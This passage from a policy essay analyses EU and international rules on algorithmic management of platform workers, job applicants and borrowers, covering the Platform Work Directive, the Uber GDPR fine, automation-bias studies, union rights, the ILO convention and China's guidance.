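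PPC Land calculated that the fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR. Uber told Sterling, of Reuters, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also argued that the decisions had affected few drivers, citing 126 deactivations for low ratings in Europe in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it is a poor guide to the total number of drivers affected.

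Uber has since stopped the violations and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Companies have overturned or are still contesting close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR, according to an analysis that PPC Land cites.

The Directive would have made the case simpler. Under Article 10(5), the regulator would have needed to show only that software had blocked the drivers. It would not have had to consider whether a block affected them significantly or whether one of the GDPR's exceptions applied. The fact that the fraud suspensions were short would not have been a defence, although it might have reduced the fine. The maximum fine would have been the same, because the Directive adopts the GDPR's ceiling.

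The drivers themselves would have gained more. Each would have been entitled to written reasons on the day of the block and a reply within two weeks of asking for a review, whereas the regulator took about six years to rule on their complaint. Unlike Article 22's protection, these rights would have applied even if an Uber employee had reviewed every flag.

### How reviewers respond to automated advice

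Having an employee review every flag helps drivers only if the employee is willing and able to disagree with it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for hiring and lending in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They asked 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make decisions with advice from either a program that discriminated or one designed to be fair. Participants followed both programs equally often. Interviews with participants suggested that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and needed guidance on when to override the advice.

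Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen CVs of similar quality with simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants were online and had no job at stake, but a recruiter with hundreds of CVs to read also has reasons to accept a ready-made ranking.

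Better software can make reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters 44 CVs each. Those who worked with a more accurate AI spent less time on the CVs, accepted its choice more readily and judged the applicants less accurately than those with a weaker AI. An employer that upgrades its screening software may therefore get worse human review.

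Reviewers who do disagree are often wrong. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation had employees who left sooner. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined American judges who could overrule an algorithm's advice on bail. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of information the algorithm lacked.

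Extra information also seems to explain the result of the most encouraging field study. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a US child-protection hotline where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. The staff did not know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. They had spoken to the callers and could look up the family's records, so they had grounds to doubt a score that did not fit what they knew.

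*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the person alone was better than the AI alone, and to hurt when the AI was better. A human decision is therefore most useful when the reviewer has relevant information that the software lacks, and has time to use it.

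### Suspensions, job applications and loans

A platform can meet both conditions for suspensions. The courier has a history with the platform, so the reviewer can check which orders she carried and where she was, and call the restaurant. The courier can also supply facts. Many deactivated workers in the Texas survey later cleared their names, which suggests that a second look can find many mistakes.

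A recruiter who checks a rejection usually has only the CV that the software has already processed. He may notice that the software missed a forklift licence, but he can't make calls about each of several thousand applicants he doesn't know. The costs also differ, as a simple calculation with invented figures shows.

| | Courier platform, one month | Large employer, one recruitment round |
|---|---|---|
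| Adverse decisions | 100 suspensions | 10,000 rejections |
| Time for a careful look | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| A human decides every case | 50 hours | 1,667 hours |
| Share who ask for a review | 40% | 3% |
| Review on request only | 20 hours | 50 hours |

Having a person decide every case takes the platform 30 hours more than review on request, and it can prevent a wrongful suspension before the courier loses a day's pay. To do the same, the employer would need one recruiter for about a year. It would be tempted to cut the time per application from ten minutes to thirty seconds, and the experiments suggest that a hurried recruiter would mostly repeat the ranking. Each applicant also benefits less than a courier does, because a courier who wins her case gets her income back, while a successful applicant only reaches the next round, where she may still be rejected.

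An employer's size affects how practical it is to have a person read every CV. At the warehouse with 140 applicants, where a recruiter read only the 20 highest-ranked CVs, someone could read the other 120 in 20 hours. That is a reasonable amount of work to fill a permanent job, and a legal duty to read every CV could start with employers that have a similar workload. Even the Directive doesn't go this far, because Articles 10(5) and 11 protect people who already do platform work. A courier app may therefore let software reject applicants without any human decision, subject to the GDPR.

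Review on request would take employers little work in hiring, mainly because few applicants would ask for it. Nearly two in five Dutch residents do not know that they have a right to human intervention in automated decisions, according to a survey by the Dutch authority, as described by PPC Land. A rejected applicant also has to ask quickly, because a reply two weeks later may come after the job is filled. An employer could address both problems by mentioning the review in the rejection email and keeping a few interview places open for a week.

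Lending falls between the two. A bank decides about many strangers, but a borrower can give the reviewer new information, such as a payslip or proof that she has repaid a debt. Credit data are also wrong often enough to be worth checking. In a 2012 study of 1,001 American consumers, the Federal Trade Commission found that about one in five had an error that a credit bureau corrected after they disputed it, and that about one in twenty might have qualified for cheaper credit as a result. A borrower can still use the loan a fortnight later, so the Directive's two-week limit would suit her better than it suits a job applicant. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive already lets her request human intervention, but without that deadline.

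Requiring a human to decide every loan would probably add little. In the SCHUFA case, a poor score led banks to refuse the loan almost every time, even though their employees could have decided otherwise.

Large employers could use the 50 hours another way. A recruiter could read 300 rejected CVs chosen at random, without seeing their scores. If 5% of the software's rejections were wrong, he would expect to find about 15 wrongly rejected CVs. He might notice that most of them used the same two-column layout, which the software could not read. The employer could then rescore every CV with that layout, including those of applicants who never complained.

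## Duties that depend on the employment relationship

A platform must involve workers' representatives when it evaluates its automated decisions every two years, whereas an employer that checks its hiring software by reading a random sample of rejected CVs doesn't have to show the results to anyone outside the company. However, only employees have representatives with the right to take part in the platform's evaluation. The Directive gives self-employed couriers nearly all of its individual rights but far fewer of its collective ones. This split comes more from the EU's treaties than from any difference in how dispatch software treats the two groups.

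### Two legal bases

The European Union based the Directive's labour rules on Article 153 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and its data-protection rules on Article 16.

Article 1(2) of the Directive covers workers and the self-employed in separate paragraphs. The first gives workers minimum rights. The second extends the measures on algorithmic management to the self-employed, but only as rules on processing personal data. Recital 16 links each aim to the treaty article it is based on. According to recital 54, the self-employed share the rights to transparency and human review and the limits on data collection, but not the rights on health and safety or on information and consultation, which EU law reserves for workers.

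Article 16, the treaty article on data protection, was a late addition to the directive's legal basis. Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek (2022), in *De-gigging the labour market?*, found no mention of it in the paper that the European Commission used for its second consultation of unions and employers. The Commission had suggested treaty articles on self-employment, the internal market or, failing those, a catch-all power. It needed a legal basis beyond labour law because about nine in ten platforms classified the people working through them as self-employed. Article 16 allowed the directive to cover those people, but it could not support rules unrelated to personal data, so only some of the rules in the chapter on algorithmic management cover them.

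| Article | Duty | Main basis | Are the self-employed covered? | What their representatives can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Not to process certain data, such as emotional state or private conversations | Data protection | Yes | No specific role |
| 8 | Assess data-protection risks | Data protection | Yes | Give their views and receive the assessment |
| 9 | Disclose the general rule | Data protection | Yes | Receive the detailed version |
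| 10 | Evaluate decisions; leave suspensions to a human | Mostly data protection | Yes | Receive the results, but take no part in the evaluation |
| 11 | Explain and review decisions | Data protection | Yes, except business users | Request a review, if national law allows |
| 12 | Protect health and safety | Labour law | No | Nothing |
| 13 | Inform and consult representatives | Labour law | No | Nothing |
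| 14 | Inform workers directly if they have no representatives | Labour law | No | Nothing |

The legal basis also affects enforcement. Data-protection authorities supervise Articles 7 to 11 where personal data are involved, and breaches can bring fines up to the GDPR's ceiling. For Articles 12 to 14, each country sets its own penalties, which only have to be effective, dissuasive and proportionate.

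Article 16 of the treaty is not limited to work, so the EU could use it to give job applicants and borrowers rights modelled on Articles 7 to 11 of the directive. It would need a different legal basis to copy Articles 12 to 14 for borrowers.

### The same street, two sets of safety rules

Article 12 requires a platform to assess whether its systems could cause accidents, stress or physical strain, and to take preventive measures. It also forbids using those systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on platform workers. If an app shortened the time allowed for a delivery whenever couriers beat the current limit, an employed courier could argue that this pushes her to run red lights. A self-employed courier using the same app could not rely on Article 12.

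Durri (2025), in *Connecting the dots between the Platform Work Directive and the existing EU social acquis*, cites the safety rules as a prominent example of rights that cover only some of the people who do platform work. Wray (2026), in *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for the European Trade Union Confederation, urges governments to extend these rules to everyone working through an app. The guide's suggestions include compulsory breaks and a ban on audible alerts while a vehicle is moving. Governments can add such rules because the Directive sets only minimum standards.

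A courier's contract doesn't settle whether she is an employee or self-employed. Wray cites labour lawyer Christina Hießl's count of European rulings on platform workers' status up to February 2024. Courts found that the person was an employee in 508 rulings, self-employed in 143, and in some other category in 49. Many couriers who appear to fall outside Article 12 may therefore be entitled to its protection, but may first have to win a case about their status.

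### Consultation, a paid expert and a private channel

Workers' representatives receive detailed notice in advance, and Article 13 also gives them a right to consultation, an exchange of views while the decision is still open. This right covers decisions likely to introduce a system or substantially change how it is used. The procedure comes from a 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees, under which the two sides discuss changes to the organisation of work with a view to reaching an agreement. The employer can still go ahead without one. That directive exempts small companies, so Article 13 probably does too.

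The representatives can choose an expert to help them examine the plans. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, provided the cost is proportionate. Since the Directive generally uses "workers" for employees, a platform with 200 employees and 5,000 self-employed couriers apparently wouldn't have to pay, even though its software manages both groups. The right to an expert covers only matters that require consultation, so a union that wants help with the two-yearly evaluation may have to pay for it. Wray therefore proposes extending the right to the whole chapter.

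If employed couriers have no representatives, Article 14 requires the platform to inform them directly in writing. It does not have to consult them.

Self-employed couriers can have representatives too, but only as far as national law and practice provide for them. The Directive's original text omitted the half of the definition that follows "national law and practice", and the European Union added the missing words in February 2025. Under Article 15, these representatives can act only on the protection of personal data. They can read the detailed rule and the evaluation results, but the platform doesn't have to consult them before it changes the rule. Wray's guide wrongly treats the evaluation results as unavailable to them.

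One collective right does cover everyone. Article 20 requires platforms to let people contact each other and their representatives privately, through the app or by similarly effective means, and forbids platforms from reading the messages. Couriers need this because they have no canteen or noticeboard. According to Wray, the Commission's expert group thinks a group chat on social media is unlikely to be enough. Wray also argues that a platform would have to hire an outside company to run the channel, because someone must moderate it and the platform isn't allowed to read the messages.

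### What a union can do with the dispatch score

Suppose our courier learns that her acceptance rate makes up half of her dispatch score. She can accept more jobs, including badly paid ones. If she raises her rate by 0.1, her score rises by 0.05 and she overtakes a few colleagues. But if every courier does the same, all their scores rise by 0.05, and they have all taken worse jobs without moving up the queue.

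A union can try to change the formula instead. If a courier falls ill while logged in and misses a run of offers, her acceptance rate might drop from 0.9 to 0.7, and she would lose 0.10 points. To make up for that, she would have to be closer to the restaurant by half the proximity scale. The union could ask the platform to ignore offers missed through illness, which would eliminate the loss. It could also propose cutting the weight on acceptance to 0.3 and raising the weight on proximity to 0.4. She would then lose 0.06 points and could make them up with 0.15 of the proximity scale. Couriers who live far from the busy streets might object, so the union would have to settle that among its members first.

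Otto (2022) similarly argued about the draft Directive, in *A step towards digital self- & co-determination*, that giving the information to representatives was crucial for making the content of the algorithm negotiable between the two sides. Just Eat's Spanish subsidiary took a step towards this in 2021, when its agreement with the unions CCOO and UGT set up a joint committee on the company's algorithm.

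### Spain's rule for works councils

Since 2021, Spain has required companies to inform works councils, which employees elect to represent them, about algorithms that affect decisions about working conditions or about getting and keeping a job. Companies must disclose the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind these algorithms, according to the official gazette (BOE, 2021). The rule is part of a law on delivery riders that grew out of court rulings and an agreement between the government, unions and employers, as *La larga marcha hacia el trabajo formal* (Baylos, 2022) describes.

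The rule applies to employers beyond platforms, so it covers a supermarket chain as well as a courier app. Opponents who challenged the law in the Constitutional Court called such a general duty "extravagant" in legislation about one sector (BOE, 2023), but the rule is still in force.

The phrase "rules and instructions" may entitle representatives to more information than Article 9 does. According to Wray, CCOO's *Guía para la intervención sindical*, a handbook for union negotiators, interprets the main parameters as including the variables, the weight of each variable, and the rules and instructions that govern them. Under that interpretation, representatives would be entitled to the whole formula for the dispatch score.

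CCOO goes further and argues that representatives should get the source code, or something equivalent, when the documents don't let them reconstruct how a system decides. They would have to keep it confidential. The statute doesn't mention code. CCOO relies on a 2025 Supreme Court judgment that ordered the government to give a transparency group, Civio, the code of its program for deciding who qualifies for an electricity discount. A private employer could reply that the case concerned a public body.

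Spain's rule also covers hiring. A guide from the labour ministry, the Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social, separates companies' duties to workers' representatives from their duties to the individuals affected. For example, if a recruiter rejects a CV with the help of a ranking, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR because a person took part in the decision. The works council can still ask about the ranking, because the Spanish rule covers any algorithm that affects the decision.

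However, a works council is an imperfect safeguard for job applicants. Applicants don't vote for it, and the employees who do may prefer a system that favours internal candidates or their own friends. The council would probably notice a criterion that threatened existing staff sooner than one that excluded outside applicants.

*Derecho de información algorítmica de los representantes de los trabajadores* (2024) argues that whoever configures the algorithm holds most of the power to manage the company. If so, a works council that only receives information gains none of that power. It would need a collective agreement or a credible threat of conflict to get the settings changed.

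### Italian unions in court

Italian unions have challenged in court both a rule and a company's failure to disclose one. Three unions from the CGIL confederation brought the Bologna case against Deliveroo, which penalised riders for missed shifts by lowering them in the ranking that decided who could book the next week's shifts first. Italian anti-discrimination law let the unions sue over the rule's collective effect without naming a rider it had harmed. The court awarded the unions €50,000.

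A rider suing alone would have had a harder case. She would have needed to show that striking had lowered her ranking and that she had lost particular shifts as a result. She would also have been suing the company that assigned her shifts.

In 2023, courts in Palermo and Turin heard claims from unions that had asked Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company, how its automated systems worked. A 2022 decree required companies to give this information to staff representatives or, where a company had none, to local branches of the main national unions. The courts held that Foodinho's failure to provide it was anti-union conduct and ordered disclosure. Only unions can bring this type of claim, so the breach wronged the unions as well as the riders.

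The decree also covered some freelancers whose work the client organises, so it gave unions a right to information about people who are not strictly employees, a right that Article 13 does not give them. In May 2023, the government narrowed the duty to fully automated systems.

### Four features of work

Four features of work could justify stronger duties to workers than to other people whom software assesses: a continuing relationship, economic dependence, the power to direct workers' conduct, and existing representatives. The Directive's preamble mentions all four, but they do not always occur together.

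| Feature | Employee | Self-employed courier | Job applicant | Borrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing relationship | Yes | Yes, while she uses the app | No | With the lender, only once she has a loan; with a credit bureau, for years |
| Economic dependence | Usually | Varies widely | Needs a job, but rarely from one particular employer | Needs credit, but can often try another lender |
| Power to direct conduct | Yes | Often, in practice | No | Very little |
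| Existing representatives | Often | If national law provides for them | No | Consumer groups, which borrowers don't elect |

A continuing relationship is the best argument for consultation before a change. A courier who has arranged her week around one formula will suffer if the platform replaces it overnight, whereas an applicant usually encounters only one version. The argument applies to borrowers better than one might expect, because a credit bureau may score the same person for decades and she can't opt out.

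Economic dependence only partly supports treating platform work as a special case, since it would justify protecting some borrowers at least as strongly as some couriers. Recital 39 rules out consent as a basis for processing couriers' data because people who need the work often have no real choice. But according to recital 6, most people who do platform work have another job or source of income. A student who delivers meals two evenings a week may depend less on the platform than a family depends on a mortgage decision.

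The power to direct conduct separates work from lending and recruitment much more clearly. Dispatch software directs where a courier goes and penalizes her for being slow, which can lead to physical injury. A credit model may encourage a borrower to pay her bills on time, but it doesn't make her rush through traffic. Article 12 would therefore have little application in lending or in the selection of applicants.

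Courts have given weight to this power regardless of what the contract says. A tribunal in Padua ruled in 2019 that the true employer of some warehouse pickers was the client, whose software tracked their speed and breaks, rather than the subcontractor that had hired them. Wray describes this case and a 2025 judgment of the Brussels Labour Court, which found that an Uber driver was an employee partly because he could not influence how the app allocated trips. In a Spanish case that a union federation brought against Banco Santander, the bank's use of algorithms to control a contractor's staff was a sign of unlawful labour supply, as Simancas Méndez (2023) explains in *Uso de algoritmos por empresa principal para control de personas trabajadoras*.

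By this measure, the Directive is wrong to limit Articles 12 and 13 to employees, even though the EU's treaty powers explain the limit. A self-employed courier whose app sets her route and price needs those protections for the same reasons as an employee. Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek report that algorithmic practices have essentially the same effect on both.

The fourth feature, representation, exists partly because of the law. Couriers had few representatives when platforms were new, and Article 20 of the Directive now requires a channel through which unions can reach them. Competition law used to be another obstacle, since freelancers who bargained together risked forming an illegal cartel. In 2022 the Commission issued guidelines under which collective agreements between platforms and self-employed people without staff fall outside the ban on cartels. Legislators could also build up representation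 for borrowers, but a channel like Article 20's would be a poor way to start, because few people would want their bank to put them in touch with others it had refused.

### Consumer groups, collective actions and regulators

People who want to extend the collective duties beyond work can point to several substitutes for a union. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that national law may let a consumer association sue over breaches of the GDPR without a mandate from any individual. It confirmed in 2024 that these breaches can include a failure to inform people properly about how a company uses their data. Both rulings concerned a German consumer federation's claim against Meta. A similar group could sue a lender that described its scoring in empty phrases, and it could hire the same kind of expert that a union would.

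A separate EU directive lets approved groups seek injunctions and compensation for consumers. Job applicants gain less from it because they aren't acting as consumers when they apply for work. They would have to authorise a non-profit body to act for them under the GDPR or rely on national law. The collective claim over Uber's pay shows that a foundation can gather evidence from scattered individuals, but those drivers had months of ride records to contribute, while an applicant has only a rejection email.

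Regulators can demand confidential documents, test a model on thousands of cases and order a company to stop using it, and they don't need members to do so. A well-staffed authority may be better at detecting an unlawful rule than a works council with a part-time expert.

None of these bodies bargains over a lawful rule, though. Suppose a lender's model penalises a late €20 phone bill as heavily as a missed mortgage payment. If the lender can show that both predict default, a consumer group may have no legal ground for complaint. A union could ask for a change to a similarly harsh rule in a dispatch system and offer something in return, such as support for a new shift pattern. Its members could also refuse to work. Article 28 of the Directive also allows collective agreements to set more specific rules on disclosure, oversight and review.

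Consumer groups also lack a way to decide whose interests come first. A lighter penalty for late phone bills helps forgetful borrowers, but the lender may respond by charging everyone slightly more. Union members can vote on a trade-off like this, but a lender's customers cannot.

The objection counts for less where unions are weak. A platform can consult workers' representatives under Article 13 and then introduce the system unchanged, and if few couriers have joined the union, it may face no consequences. Legislators can also settle some questions for borrowers without any bargaining. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, for example, bars lenders from using social networks as a source of information about creditworthiness. That rule binds every lender at once, unlike a union agreement with a single platform, but legislators won't reconsider how much a late phone bill should count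 each time a bank updates its model.

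## Extension to ordinary employers and to other countries

An ordinary employee's work usually has all four features that can justify strong duties, so if the Directive's duties can spread beyond platforms, they should reach supermarkets and warehouses first. In December 2025, the European Parliament asked for a law extending some of these duties to ordinary employers, using definitions from the Directive. But it did not ask that employers disclose the main parameters their systems use and the relative importance of each, and a 2026 international convention on platform work omits this requirement too. Lawmakers have so far borrowed the Directive's rules on explanations and human involvement more readily than its most exact rule on disclosure.

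### The European Parliament's request

The European Parliament cannot propose EU laws, but an absolute majority of its 720 members can ask the Commission to do so. On 17 December 2025 it adopted *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. The employment committee had wanted the Commission to introduce a law, according to the press release *MEPs call for new rules on the use of algorithmic management*. Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a 'proposal'* reports that the centre-right European People's Party then had the word "legislative" removed, so the final text requests only a "proposal". The text still cites the Directive's two legal bases, both of which allow the EU to legislate.

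The annex to the resolution lists what the proposal should contain. It defines algorithmic management by reference to the Directive, so the term includes software that supports a manager's decision without making it. Many of the duties also follow the Directive, though some are stricter and others weaker.

| Subject | Platform Work Directive | Parliament's request |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and the self-employed on platforms | Employees of any employer |
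| General rule | Main parameters and their relative importance | A general description of the system's purpose, decisions and functioning |
| Job applicants | The main parameters, before selection starts | "Relevant information" when they apply |
| Reasons for one decision | For any decision; in writing for the most serious, by the day they take effect | For decisions on essential matters such as pay and shifts; oral or written, in reasonable time |
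| Decisions reserved for humans | Suspension, termination and similar | Hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, pay changes and discipline |
| Review of one decision | Reply within two weeks | No deadline |
| Checks on the whole system | Evaluation every two years | Continuous oversight, and a review if workers raise a justified concern |

The weaker disclosure rule would make a practical difference to, say, a supermarket cashier whose rota comes from a program. Under the Parliament's wording, her employer could probably write:

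> Software drafts the weekly rota to match staff to expected customers. It uses your availability, contract hours and punctuality record. A manager approves every rota.

Under the Parliament's text, a worker would not learn whether one late arrival loses her a Saturday shift or makes almost no difference. Under a rule like Article 9, the employer would have to tell her how much punctuality counts. The Parliament also limited the description to what workers need to do their jobs, understand the system's influence and exercise their rights. Workers' representatives could ask for further details. The annex separately calls for protection at least equivalent to the Directive's, which the Commission could use to justify restoring disclosure of the main parameters.

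The request is stricter about hiring than the Directive is. It would require a human to make decisions on the "initiation" of employment, which would cover applicants, whereas Article 10(5) protects only people who already work for a platform. If a rejection counts as such a decision, a large employer could no longer let software turn down thousands of applicants. The employer might argue, however, that refusing an interview is only a step towards a decision.

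The committee's first draft, from June 2025, covered self-employed people without staff as well as workers, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog. The adopted text covers only workers, although the Directive had shown that data-protection law can support rights for the self-employed.

### The Commission's answer and the Quality Jobs Act

The Commission had three months to reply. After discussing the resolution on 10 March 2026, it welcomed the Parliament's aims and noted the request without promising a law. A parliamentary source called this "real doublespeak", according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, had already reported that the Commission was internally deadlocked over whether to include binding rules on algorithmic management in its planned Quality Jobs Act.

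By late 2026 those rules were back in the plan. The Commission is due to present the Act on 15 December. Drafts seen by journalists would ban dismissal by algorithm, let unions request reviews of flawed systems, provide compensation for harm, and create a right to disconnect, according to Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026). The ban resembles Article 10(5) of the Directive. The union-requested review is closer to the Parliament's text, since the Directive sets a fixed two-year cycle for reviews.

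The drafts would also stop employers from using AI on workers' brain data to assess their cognitive abilities or monitor their mental state. The Parliament had asked for a ban on processing data about neurological states and cognitive activity, which the Directive does not mention. *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two of the three drafts Politico saw contain safety exemptions, which could allow a company to check a driver for fatigue but not for productivity. The drafts are undated and the text may still change, so it is too early to say how much employers would have to disclose about the main parameters of their systems.

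Even a strong proposal would take years to help the cashier. The Platform Work Directive's transposition deadline fell five years after the Commission proposed it. On the same timetable, a proposal made in December 2026 would give employees their new rights in December 2031.

### How many employers use algorithmic management

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. It asked whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of tool, of which four instruct workers, seven monitor them and four evaluate them. According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, an average of 79% of managers in the four European countries said their firms used at least one, compared with 90% in the United States and 40% in Japan.

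Those rates are high partly because the definition includes software that only collects data about workers, so a program that records working hours can count. Among the European firms, 69% used tools to instruct workers and 67% used tools to monitor them, but only 35% used tools to evaluate performance. Across all six countries, 14% of firms used software to sanction poor performance and 23% used it to reward good performance. A duty to disclose would therefore affect most employers, while the Directive's rules on written reasons and human decisions would affect far fewer.

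Other surveys give very different totals. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study the Parliament commissioned before its vote, compares several of them and warns that they cover different respondents and count different things.

| Survey | Unit counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Firms in four EU countries, as reported by managers | 79% |
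| Eurobarometer | Workers in the EU | 51.3% |
| European Working Conditions Survey, 2024 | Workers in the EU | 42.3% |
| European Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks, 2024 | Firms | 14.5% |

The average is 42.3%, but the share ranges from 27% of workers in Greece to 70% in Denmark. De Micheli and colleagues estimate that the average could rise to 55.5% in the medium term, with slightly more stress and measurably worse work-life balance if the EU does nothing. Even the lowest figure in the table means that algorithmic management is no longer confined to platforms. A firm may use such software on only a few employees, so surveys of workers show better than surveys of firms how many people new rights would help.

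Employers and employees also disagree about how much employers already disclose. According to survey results cited in the European Parliament's resolution, more than half of employers and managers say they have told staff about the digital technologies they use, but fewer than half of employees say they have been told. Only 18% of employees say they received a detailed explanation. Some employers could not easily give one, since 27% of the managers who use these tools told the OECD that they had trouble following the software's logic.

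### Whether the GDPR and the AI Act are enough

Employers' groups opposed the Parliament's request. Before the plenary vote, Bitkom, which represents Germany's digital industry, urged MEPs to reject it. The most serious objection is that the GDPR and the AI Act already have rules on software that decides about staff, and that a third set would make small firms pay lawyers to work out which of three similar notices they owe. The Parliament partly accepted this argument and asked the Commission to test the effects on small firms, fill only the remaining gaps and avoid overlapping laws.

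Labour lawyers reply that the gaps are large. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that a system can satisfy data-protection law while setting unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. Suppose a warehouse raises its target from 100 to 130 items an hour using a formula that an engineer wrote by hand. The AI Act probably does not apply, because the formula is not AI. A supervisor signs every warning, so the employer can argue that no decision is solely automated. An employee can obtain her own picking records under the GDPR, but they won't show how the firm arrived at 130, and data-protection law doesn't require anyone to discuss the number with her.

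General labour law fills some of that gap, since employers must already assess safety risks and consult representatives about major changes. But De Micheli and colleagues found that the consultation rules exempt small firms and do not explicitly cover the introduction of algorithmic management, and that the AI Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights does not apply to most private employers. They compared three remedies: a non-binding recommendation, amendments to several labour directives, and a new law on algorithmic management. They judged that a new law would give companies the most legal certainty and could avoid burdening those that don't use such software.

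The objection is therefore more convincing for individual rights than for collective ones. A new law could rely on the GDPR for access to data and let one notice satisfy several duties, which would address much of the complaint about paperwork. It would still have to add safety rules for software that sets the pace of work and a clear duty to consult.

Unions want more than consultation. TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD, called the adoption rates in the OECD survey "alarming" and the protections inadequate. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that collective bargaining should cover both the design and the introduction of a system, because employees who hear about software shortly before it is installed have no real influence. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. Three firms are too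 few to show that this would happen elsewhere. Susanna Salovaara, who heads the Finnish unions' office in Brussels, fears that the political climate will weaken the EU's rules, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* ("My boss is an algorithm", 2026).

### The 2026 convention on platform work

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted the first international treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. Delegates approved the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), known as Convention 193, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The American and New Zealand governments voted against it, and the British and Indian governments abstained, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

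Its definition of a platform closely resembles the Directive's. Both cover paid work that a platform organises at a customer's request with the help of automated systems, whether the work takes place online or in a particular location. The similarity suggests that the drafters knew the EU text. The disclosure duty, however, is much weaker. Article 13 of the convention requires platforms to tell people that they use automated systems to monitor or evaluate work or to generate decisions, and to what extent this affects working conditions or access to work. It does not mention parameters, their importance, the data used or later changes to the system. A courier platform could probably comply with two sentences:

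> We use software to offer jobs and evaluate couriers. It has a large effect on how many jobs you are offered.

Our courier would learn about her acceptance rate only after she had lost work because of it. Article 15 entitles her, on request, to a written explanation of significant decisions that harm her working arrangements and access to work. She can also have a suspension, a termination or a refusal to pay reviewed "as appropriate". The platform must provide "appropriate human involvement", but the convention does not require a human to make the original decision.

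De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that a review must involve a person who can examine the facts and reverse the outcome. This reading is sensible, since a program that only repeats its own calculation has not reviewed the decision. But he advised the workers' side during the talks, and employers may read the clause differently. The workers' and employers' spokespersons negotiated Article 15 behind closed doors, so there is little record of what they meant. The convention also obliges governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, which platforms could cite when refusing to explain a score.

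The convention is more generous than the Directive in one respect, because its safety rules cover self-employed couriers and Article 12 does not. Governments may still take employment status into account when they divide up responsibilities.

The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it enters into force a year after the second ratification. No country appears to have ratified it. In September, unions in Mauritius were still lobbying their labour minister to ratify it, according to BWI's *Mauritius*, a report by an international union federation. Even if two countries ratified it this month, it would not enter into force until December 2027. EU countries that transpose Article 9 of the Directive will already exceed what Article 13 of the convention requires, so the convention's disclosure rule would matter mainly in other countries.

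### China's separate route

China's rules, like Spain's rule for works councils, began before the Commission published its proposal in December 2021, so they cannot have come from the Directive. In July 2021, eight Chinese bodies, including the human resources ministry and the national trade union federation, issued guidance on workers in "new forms of employment", such as couriers and drivers. Under the guidance, platforms were to consult unions or workers' representatives when they set or changed rules and algorithms on matters such as job allocation, pay, working time and penalties, and to publish the results. Binding regulations on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022. They require platforms that dispatch work to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that affect them.

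The ministry's February 2024 guidance gave more detail on the procedure. A platform should display its labour rules prominently, including its algorithm rules and how they operate. Before changing them, it should ask workers for comments, for example through a pop-up in the app, and tell them which suggestions it accepted. It should then announce the final version at least seven days before it takes effect, whereas Article 9 of the Directive sets no minimum notice period.

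The Chinese guidance also extends consultation to couriers without a full employment relationship, whom Article 13 of the Directive leaves out. But guidance is harder to enforce than a statute. China also permits only one trade union federation, which the Communist Party controls, so couriers can comment on a new pay formula but can't join an independent union to bargain over it.

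## AI products bought from a vendor

The Directive, the ILO convention and China's guidance all place the duty to disclose on the platform, which usually runs the software that manages its couriers. But employers and banks often buy their software from a vendor, and may know little more than applicants do about how it ranks people. The AI Act therefore requires the vendor to document its product and give the buyer instructions for using it. Little of that information reaches applicants, and a long American lawsuit shows how hard it is to get the rest in court.

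### From the model developer to the applicant

Suppose a warehouse company buys a vendor's program to screen job applicants. The vendor rents a language model from the AI developer that trained it. The program uses the model to find skills in the job advertisement and in each CV, compares the two lists using the vendor's own formula, and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. The warehouse company's recruiters see only a label, such as "good" or "low".

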